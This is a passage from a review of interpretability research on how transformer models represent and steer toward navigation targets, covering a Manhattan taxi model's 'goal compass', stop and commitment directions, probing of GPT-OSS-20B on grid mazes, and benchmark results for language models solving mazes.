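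### The goal compass

Beckmann and colleagues found a plane in the residual stream where the angle of the activity gives the straight-line direction from the taxi to the target. They call this plane the goal compass.

To find the plane, they first had to separate the direction from the taxi's position. At the southern tip of Manhattan, most targets lie to the north, so a direction that seems to mean "the target is north" might only mean "the taxi is in the south". They therefore subtracted each intersection's average from the activity recorded there. They then sorted the remaining activity into 16 groups by bearing, each covering 22.5°, and averaged each group. If μ_b is the centred average for group b, and θ_b is the bearing at the middle of that group, the two axes of the plane are

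v_cos = Σ_b cos(θ_b) μ_b
v_sin = Σ_b sin(θ_b) μ_b,

where the sums run over all 16 groups. They scaled both axes to length 1.

If the group averages lie on a circle, these sums recover it. Suppose the circle has radius r, so that μ_b = r(cos θ_b · p + sin θ_b · q) for perpendicular unit vectors p and q. Over 16 evenly spaced bearings, the squared cosines add up to 8, as do the squared sines, and the products of sine and cosine add up to 0. The first sum is therefore 8rp and the second is 8rq, and scaling them to unit length gives p and q.

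To read the bearing from a new state, the researchers subtracted a fixed average from the residual stream to get h, then calculated

θ = atan2(h · v_sin, h · v_cos),

which is the angle of h within the plane. If bearings run clockwise from north and the two readings are 0.87 and 0.5, for example, the target is at 60°, roughly east-north-east.

They fitted the plane on 6,000 rides and tested it on 3,000 others, leaving out states fewer than three moves from the target. The compass was most accurate at layer 16, with a median error of 18.1°, compared with 90° for random guessing. Neighbouring moves are usually 45° apart, so the compass can narrow the choice to one or two of them.

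The compass passes the test of presence because its information is at the position where the model chooses the next move, but it doesn't identify the target. Every intersection due north of the taxi gives the same bearing, and the bearing to a single target can change after each move. The compass results from an earlier comparison between the target and the taxi's position, and Beckmann and colleagues don't trace how the model makes that comparison. They can read latitude and longitude very accurately from the directions for the intersections, so the coordinates needed to calculate the bearing are available, but they haven't shown that the model uses them.

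Changing the taxi's position stored at layer 11 from X to T could help test whether the model's encoded direction to the destination depends on it. If it does, that direction should turn a few layers later.

### Turning the compass

To steer the taxi, Beckmann and colleagues removed the existing compass reading at layer 15 and added a new one. If h_rest is the residual stream without its component in the compass plane, and d(θ) is the unit vector for bearing θ, the new stream is

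h_rest + α‖h_rest‖ d(θ).

They set α to 1, repeated the edit at every move, and let the model make up to 12 legal moves, taking its first choice each time. They then compared the direction from the route's start to its end with the direction they had set.

Across 16 bearings, the median difference was 18.1° and the average was 24.5°. The median happens to match the error in reading the compass. The streets allowed much greater accuracy, since the best possible set of 12 moves had a median error of 1.0°. The taxi followed the compass best along Manhattan's long axis.

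This is a strong result, because simply damaging the model's activity would be unlikely to send taxis the right way for 16 different bearings. The edit is large, since the new compass reading is as long as the rest of the activity combined. But an edit a quarter as strong still worked well in a smaller test with two opposite bearings. The average cosine between the taxi's direction and the chosen one (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.83, compared with 0.92 at full strength.

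Turning the compass changes the taxi's direction but not its target. To send the taxi to a particular intersection this way, a researcher would have to update the bearing after each move and then make the model stop there.

The steering test counts only legal moves, so it can't show whether the steered model would still keep to legal moves. An estimate by Beckmann and colleagues of how the direction for an intersection affects the scores of possible moves suggests why it might. Legal moves scored around +12 and illegal moves around −4, a gap of 16 points. Among legal moves, turning the compass from pointing away from the target to pointing towards it changed the scores by only 1.94 in favour of moves towards the target. Scores act through an exponential, so a change of 1.94 multiplies the odds of such a move by about seven, while a gap of 16 corresponds to a factor of nearly nine million.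 These estimates come from partway through the network, but they suggest that the compass can easily settle a choice between legal moves and can rarely make the model choose an illegal one.

### Removing the compass

The ablation tests this division of labour more directly. Beckmann and colleagues removed the compass plane at layer 18 and let the model complete whole rides of up to 128 moves. They counted a ride as successful if it visited the target at any point:

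| Moves from origin to target | Compass intact | Compass removed | Random plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 12–17 | 99% | 38% | 98% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% | 94% |

Without the compass, between 99.5 and 99.7 per cent of moves were still legal, but the taxi often didn't find the target. Removing a random plane made almost no difference, so these failures aren't simply due to removing two dimensions from the stream.

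At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, about 39 per cent of 100-move rides would contain at least one illegal move if the errors were independent. Even if every such ride failed, arrivals in the last row would fall only to about 57 per cent, so illegal moves can't account for most of the loss.

The model may have reached the remaining destinations by chance, without another way to steer. A taxi that wanders for up to 128 moves will visit many nearby intersections, which would explain why the model still did best on short trips. Beckmann and colleagues don't report how often a random driver would reach the same targets, so it is hard to tell how much of the 23 per cent is due to chance.

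Later layers could still read the target from the prompt, but arrivals fell so much that these layers clearly can't fully replace the compass.

### Stopping at the target

The compass guides the taxi toward its destination but doesn't indicate when it has arrived. Beckmann and colleagues found a separate direction for that, the at-goal feature. For each of 1,500 points in recorded rides, they gave the model the same origin and moves with two different targets, one at the taxi's current intersection and one at least 15 moves away. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. At layer 20, it distinguished them perfectly on held-out examples.

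Adding this direction while the taxi was far from its target made the end token the model's first choice in 98.3 per cent of cases. A random direction of the same size never had this effect. The taxi model therefore has a stop signal, whereas the existence of one in hallway was only a conjecture.

The model can also stop when the at-goal feature is inactive. On long trips, the feature was active at 93 per cent of correct stops. Among rides that stopped in the wrong place or reached the length limit, it was active at only 13 per cent of final positions, although the model still gave the end token a high probability there. A separate "give-up" direction, which becomes active late in a ride when the target is still far away, also makes the model stop.

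When the taxi is at the target, the model gives the end token an average probability of only 0.55, because a random walk can pass through its eventual endpoint and come back later. Beckmann and colleagues compared training rides that were ending at the target with rides that were only passing through. This comparison gave them the commit-to-goal direction at layer 16, which also affects how directly the taxi travels.

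They tested the direction on trips with the target 10 to 25 moves away. Normally, the rides that ended at the target were 3.72 times as long as the shortest route. Pushing the model towards commitment reduced this ratio to 1.26, while the share of rides that ended at the target fell only from 94.7 to 88.6 per cent. Pushing the other way raised the ratio to 4.64 and reduced the share to 41.7 per cent.

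The model can therefore travel much more directly than it usually does. Its routes are long partly because it learned to imitate random walks, so they are poor evidence of how well it represents the target's location. Commitment also tends to increase late in a ride, as one would expect if the model's tendency to move towards the target depends on how many moves are left. The commit-to-goal direction might work by increasing the compass's influence, but the researchers don't test this.

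### A compass without a reliable map

Beckmann and colleagues looked for the same features in the models trained on shortest routes. They also examined two smaller models trained on random walks, both from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). One learned only to predict the next token. The other, called NextLat, also learned to predict its own next internal state from its current state and the next move.

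| Training | Intersections read reliably | Intersections where moving the taxi usually works | Next intersection predicted | Compass steering error | Successful rides with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 25.8° | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 23.2° | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large model | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 18.1° | 63.1% |
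| Random walks, small model | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 17.3° | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small NextLat model | 99.9% | 87.1% | 94.8% | 17.6° | 78.5% |

The models trained on shortest routes have much worse maps than the others, but their compasses work almost as well, so a working compass is little evidence of a good map.

The first column makes their maps look somewhat worse than they are, because it depends on differences of means. In the model trained on exact shortest routes, this method read the position correctly 53.9 per cent of the time on new rides, compared with 92.3 per cent for a trained probe. But the probe's directions were worse at moving the taxi, and the model failed completely in the detour test, so it still seems poor at using the map.

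That model also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new pairs in Vafa and colleagues' original test. A rough bearing alone is unlikely to be enough for this, since it doesn't include the lengths of the streets. The model may also have memorised pieces of common routes, which would help explain why detours reduced its performance so much.

A study of much smaller maps suggests that the difference in training matters. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models on 4×4 grids with new node names each time. A model trained on random walks developed a clear internal map, and by layer 8 it no longer needed the earlier moves to determine its position. Models trained to write shortest paths depended on those moves in every layer. But only the shortest-path models received a target, so the models differed in their task as well as in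 the kind of path they were trained on. Every model in the taxi study had a target, so that study is better evidence that random walks produce the better map.

### The compass develops first

To see when these abilities appear, Beckmann and colleagues trained another small random-walk model and tested it along the way:

| Training updates | Compass error | Intersections read reliably | Rides that stay on the streets | Successful rides with detours |
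|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 32.9° | 3.8% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| 1,500 | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% | 29.0% |
| 45,000 | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% | 59.5% |
| 300,000 | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% | 77.0% |

After 1,500 updates, the model's bearing to the destination was already fairly accurate, but the model could reliably identify fewer than one intersection in ten. This is possible because a bearing to a distant target doesn't require an exact position. If the target is 20 blocks away, misplacing the taxi by one block to the side changes the bearing by only about 3°.

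Choosing legal moves requires more precision. By that stage, the model had the complete set of legal moves right for 87 per cent of its intersection directions, yet only 3.3 per cent of rides stayed on the streets. It had learned which moves were legal at most intersections before it could reliably identify the intersection the taxi had reached. These results come from one training run, so other models may not learn these abilities in the same order.

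### The target affects the taxi's position too

The compass and the map seem to do separate jobs, but the map isn't fully independent of the target. Beckmann and colleagues took 800 partly completed rides and changed the target in the prompt but kept the origin and the moves, so the taxi was still at the same intersection. They then measured the strength of the signal for that intersection, which is the component of the residual stream along the intersection's direction.

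Replacing a target one to five moves away with one 30 to 69 moves away weakened the signal in 86.5 per cent of cases. The median drop was 59 units. Typical strengths in a related test were between about 400 and 460, so the drop is noticeable but leaves most of the signal.

The researchers suspect that the model has learned this adjustment, but its purpose is unclear. The model may need to represent its position more precisely near the target, where a one-block error could completely change the correct move. Changing the target also changes how likely the earlier moves were, so distance may not be the only cause.

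The weaker signal matters because the directions for different intersections overlap. The model fits more than 4,500 of them into a small part of its residual stream, and a weak signal can make the wrong intersection the most active. This often does no harm because intersections with similar directions tend to have the same legal moves. If the signal weakens further, the model may choose a move that is legal at the wrong intersection but not where the taxi is.

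The model departs from the streets most often when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from the target. In rides between distant points, such states accounted for 5.4 per cent of all states but 57.4 per cent of the departures. Training almost never included them, because half of the random walks ended within nine moves of where they began.

Distance to the target also affects scores on Vafa and colleagues' test of whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. When Beckmann and colleagues kept the routes fixed and changed only the target, the score fell from 0.983 for targets within four moves to 0.167 for targets more than 60 moves away. Yet the model's position was almost always readable at the end of both routes. The test therefore measures much more than whether the model represents the two routes as ending in the same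 place.

To check their explanation, they added the direction for the correct intersection after every move. For rides between distant points, the share that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the success rate with detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The original conclusion about the map was therefore too pessimistic. But more than a quarter of the rides with detours still failed, so weak position signals may not fully explain the failures.

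Whether editing the target leaves the model's map intact depends on the edit. Removing the model's internal bearing to the destination leaves nearly every move legal, so it seems to do little harm to the model's representation of its current position. Changing the whole target in the prompt weakens that representation, even though the streets stored in the weights stay the same. Measuring the position signal before and after rotating the bearing would show whether the bearing contributes to this weakening.

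### Where a compass fails

Navigating by the direction to the destination works unusually well in Manhattan. In *Compass Routing on Geometric Networks*, Kranakis, Singh and Urrutia studied a traveller who always takes the street that points closest to the destination. They observe that this gives nearly optimal walks in many cities, but they construct a network of two nested hexagons where the traveller circles forever. People may navigate similarly. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) analysed location records from two US cities and found that a model based on the direction to the goal predicted pedestrians' routes better than one based on minimising distance.

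In the 3×3 maze, the same rule would send the model straight down into the dead end at (1,0). The taxi model might get out of a dead end like this, because it samples its moves and has learned to wander. With enough wandering, it could reach most targets without a plan, by making legal moves in roughly the right direction until it gets a signal to stop.

A model can follow a bearing without considering where a move will lead later, so following one isn't search, though the experiments don't rule out that the model also searches. In Manhattan, the straight-line direction to the target usually agrees with the start of a good route, so the plane that Beckmann and colleagues found might partly encode the direction of the route. The two directions would differ where one-way streets force the shortest route to begin by heading away from the target. If the direction encoded in the plane still pointed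 straight at the target there, and the model took the correct street, it would have to be using something else to choose the street.

A compass could also work in a maze if the model arranged the cells differently from how they appear on the grid. Kranakis and colleagues prove that any tree can be drawn so that following the compass gives the shortest path between any two nodes. A maze without loops is a tree, so the 3×3 maze can be drawn this way too. A model that arranged the cells this way internally could choose every step by direction alone, but it would have to work out how the whole maze connects to build the arrangement for each new maze.

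## A general language model navigating a grid

Unlike the taxi model, which was trained only on taxi rides, a general language model is trained on all kinds of text and receives a grid as just another prompt, so it may use a target differently. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers, so the target can influence a step in a second way, through a route the model has already worked out in words.

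*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. The study measured how well the model reaches a target in a grid, then looked for a representation of the target in the model's internal activity.

### One move at a time

The prompt draws the whole grid in characters, with one token for each cell. A hash sign is a wall, an underscore is open floor, A is the current cell and G is the target. Drawn this way, the 3×3 maze from earlier sections becomes a 7×7 grid:

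```
# # # # # # #
# A _ _ _ _ #
# _ # _ # _ #
# _ # _ # _ #
# # # _ # _ #
# G _ _ # _ #
# # # # # # #
```

The model reasons briefly, chooses up, down, left or right, and receives a new drawing with A in its new place. The prompt doesn't show where A came from. In a corridor, a maze transformer can rule out the cell it has just left, but GPT-OSS-20B can't, so it needs the target even there to choose a direction.

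The grids had 7 to 15 cells on each side and six densities of obstacles, from open floor to mazes without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each. The share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floor to 66.6 per cent in the mazes. On open floor, knowing the direction of the target is enough, because every move that reduces the straight-line distance to it is correct. In a maze only one move is correct, but picking a legal move at random would still be right half the time in a corridor, so 66.6 per cent is a modest score.

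Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grids made no significant difference, and neither did swapping the origin and the target. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. The test may be too weak to show this. If the original targets already lie in all directions, a bias towards one direction would help in about as many reflected grids as it hurt, and the averages would stay the same.

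### A key with no door

Some grids contained a key as well as the target. When a locked door blocked the route and the model had to fetch the key first, it reached the target in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It rarely left the shortest path in these grids, but when it did, 75 per cent of those moves went towards the key.

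In a third set of grids, two routes were equally short and one of them passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the target in the prompt. If so, it would be a small example of a goal in the weights. But the prompt also explains how keys work and stresses that the model must pick one up before it can open a door. Those instructions alone could lead the model to move toward a key. Repeating the test with a prompt that calls K a harmless decoration would help distinguish the two explanations.

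### Reading the target before and after reasoning

Martorell (2025), in *From Text to Space*, had already found units in another general model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose activity tracks the current position in a grid. Arghal and colleagues also looked for a representation of the target. They recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activity at three formatting tokens just before the model starts to reason and at three tokens just after it finishes. They then used a probe to classify a cell as wall, open floor, current position or target, given this activity and the cell's row and column.

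The best probe, a small neural network, classified 75.7 per cent of cells correctly on 11×11 grids. This figure is hard to interpret without a control. A baseline that ignored the model and always predicted walls around the edge and open floor inside would get 119 of 121 cells right in an empty grid and about 87, or 72 per cent, in a standard maze without loops. If every cell counts equally, this baseline would probably score higher than the probe on a mixture of densities.

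The probe's estimate of the target's position is better evidence. The cell it rated most likely to be the target was on average less than two steps from the real target, even on 15×15 grids. Always guessing the centre would miss by about 6.5 steps if the target were equally likely to be anywhere inside the walls. The model's activity therefore contains the target's approximate position before the model writes any reasoning.

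A linear probe reached only 39.1 per cent, and Arghal and colleagues infer from this that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The probe's design alone could explain the result. Within one grid, the probe's input includes the same model activity for every cell and only the row and column change, so a linear classifier can only divide the grid with straight lines. The cells it labels as walls must form a single patch without holes, so it cannot correctly label even a border of walls around the grid.

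Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, used a linear probe with a separate output for each cell, much as Ivanitskiy and colleagues had used a separate probe for each wall in jirpy. In the same GPT-OSS-20B, the probe correctly classified 96.3 per cent of cells as free, blocked or not yet seen, compared with about 61 per cent for guessing from position alone. These grids were only 5×5, and the prompt listed the known cells, but the result makes a non-linear map look much less likely.

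After reasoning, the accuracy of Arghal and colleagues' map probe fell from about 75 to 60 per cent, and both the current position and the target became harder to find. To look for plans, they trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once:

| Prediction | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves all correct | 7.3% | lower than before | 0.1% |

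The activity before reasoning thus contains more information about the layout and later moves, while the activity afterwards contains more about the next move. Random guessing is a lenient control, since paths often continue in the same direction and a decoder could do better than chance by learning this, without reading any plan. The before-and-after comparison doesn't depend on that control, but it has a simple explanation. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually written down its next move and can copy it from there when processing later tokens.

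Some information about the target remains after reasoning. The average error of a probe for the number of steps left to the target fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 afterwards.

### Whether the model acts on the decoded target

If the model navigates by the map that the probe decodes, some moves that are wrong on the real grid should be right on that map. Arghal and colleagues found that this was true of 57.9 per cent of the wrong moves. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an imprecise map, with the model still heading for the target.

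Two results weaken this reading. At every grid size, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one, so the probe must miss information that the model uses. The share of excused mistakes was also highest in grids with few obstacles (88.4 per cent) and lowest in mazes (37.4 per cent). With few obstacles, two of the four moves are often correct, so an inaccurate map can easily make a wrong move look right by chance.

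Arghal and colleagues patched whole activations between pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of A or the target and required different moves, but they did not edit the decoded target position itself. Patching layer 7, 15 or 23 alone never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once changed it, but only when they patched the tokens of the grid or the token just before the move.

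Neither result shows much about how the model uses the target. Patching every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as changing the prompt, and patching every layer just before the move is almost the same as replacing the answer. Patching a single layer leaves the original target readable in the others. Layer 23 is also the last or second-to-last of the model's 24 layers, so changing the grid's tokens there can have little or no effect on the move.

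The probes therefore do not show whether the model uses the position they decode or whether that position is a by-product of reading the prompt. Beckmann and colleagues answered a similar question about the taxi model by turning its compass. The equivalent test here would change only the decoded target, have the model reason again, and check whether it makes legal moves toward the new cell.

### The written reasoning as a carrier

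*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, suggests why editing the activity has so little effect. The team ran the same model on a single 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They combined the prompt from one decision with part of the written reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. The model gave the move that matched the reasoning a probability of 60 to 67 per cent, and the move that matched the prompt 13 to 17 per cent.

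Changing the internal activity had much less effect. Steering the last tokens of the reasoning towards a chosen move worked in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing all the activity at up to 12 of those tokens with activity from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8 per cent of cases in the layer where this worked best.

The target could therefore shape the reasoning text early on and have little direct effect at the end, when the model mostly follows what it has already written. This would also explain why the target's position becomes harder to decode. The study can't test this directly because it uses a single grid with a fixed target.

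A model's activations can also contain information about the best move when the model chooses a worse one. Luo and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a 5×5 grid that it uncovers as it goes, and trained a linear probe to read the remaining distance to the target after each possible move. In 37.5 per cent of states, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The researchers describe this as knowledge that the model has but doesn't use. However, they trained the probe on the correct distances, so the probe may have combined information about the walls and the target that the model never combined.

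Pushing the activity along the probe's direction barely affected the model's preferences. Luo and colleagues then learned a different edit from how the activity changes when a cell switches between free and blocked. With this edit, the model reached the target in 64 of 100 grids instead of 58. The gain is small, and part of it may come from the procedure also replacing moves into known walls with legal ones. Because the edit was learned from changes to walls, it also doesn't test whether the model has a separate target variable.

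The clearest causal evidence in a general model comes from a programming task. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a list of small tasks to code in order, such as checking a list for palindromes, and identified attention heads that read the next task from the list. When the researchers replaced what 250 of these heads read from the list with the corresponding activity from another prompt, the model wrote code for the other prompt's next task about 94 per cent of the time. It did so even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

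The heads reread the list as the model writes, so the model doesn't have to carry the task forward from token to token. Blocking 122 of them from reading the list barely hurt performance, apparently because other heads could take over, but blocking 250 caused a sharp drop. If GPT-OSS-20B rereads its target in the same way, patches at one layer or a few tokens would fail for the same reason. A better experiment would be to swap what many heads read from the grid.

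### How well language models solve mazes

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* compares two ways of writing the same maze, as a connection list and as a drawing in characters. The researchers tested four models on 50 mazes of each size and asked for the whole path. With an instruction to reason step by step, the models solved these shares:

| Model | 5×5, list | 5×5, drawing | 9×9, list | 9×9, drawing |
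|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

The researchers conclude that the models rely on methods tied to a particular format and lack a robust model of space. They acknowledge that their evidence is purely behavioural, so a model might represent the maze internally without using that representation. Their scoring also accepts only one stored path, although the mazes contain loops and can have several shortest routes. All four models score between 26 and 34 per cent on the 5×5 drawings, despite large differences in their scores on lists, so something about the drawings or the scoring may have lowered all four scores.

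Other models do well when the grid is drawn in text characters. *From Pixels to BFS* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested grids of up to 13×13 and accepted any shortest path from a stored set of up to 50. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 90 of 100 grids drawn in characters but only 31 when they were given as images. GPT-5.5 solved 96 from images. On ten 20×20 grids it got four right, and three of those four had no route.

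Longer interactive mazes were much harder. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models, including a version of Claude, solved 6 of 150 episodes. None of the solved episodes contained a switch or a distracting object. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) reports that several small models did no better than a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells or larger.

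Language models solve far more mazes when they can write out their reasoning. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 of Rodríguez Salgado's 100 mazes. It solved all eight that were empty or nearly empty, but only 2 of the 15 in which about a quarter of the cells were walls. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, the most common failure was to head straight for the target and ignore the walls. We would expect both patterns from a model that, without written reasoning, represents the direction of the target but does not search for a path, though nobody has yet looked for such a representation inside these models.
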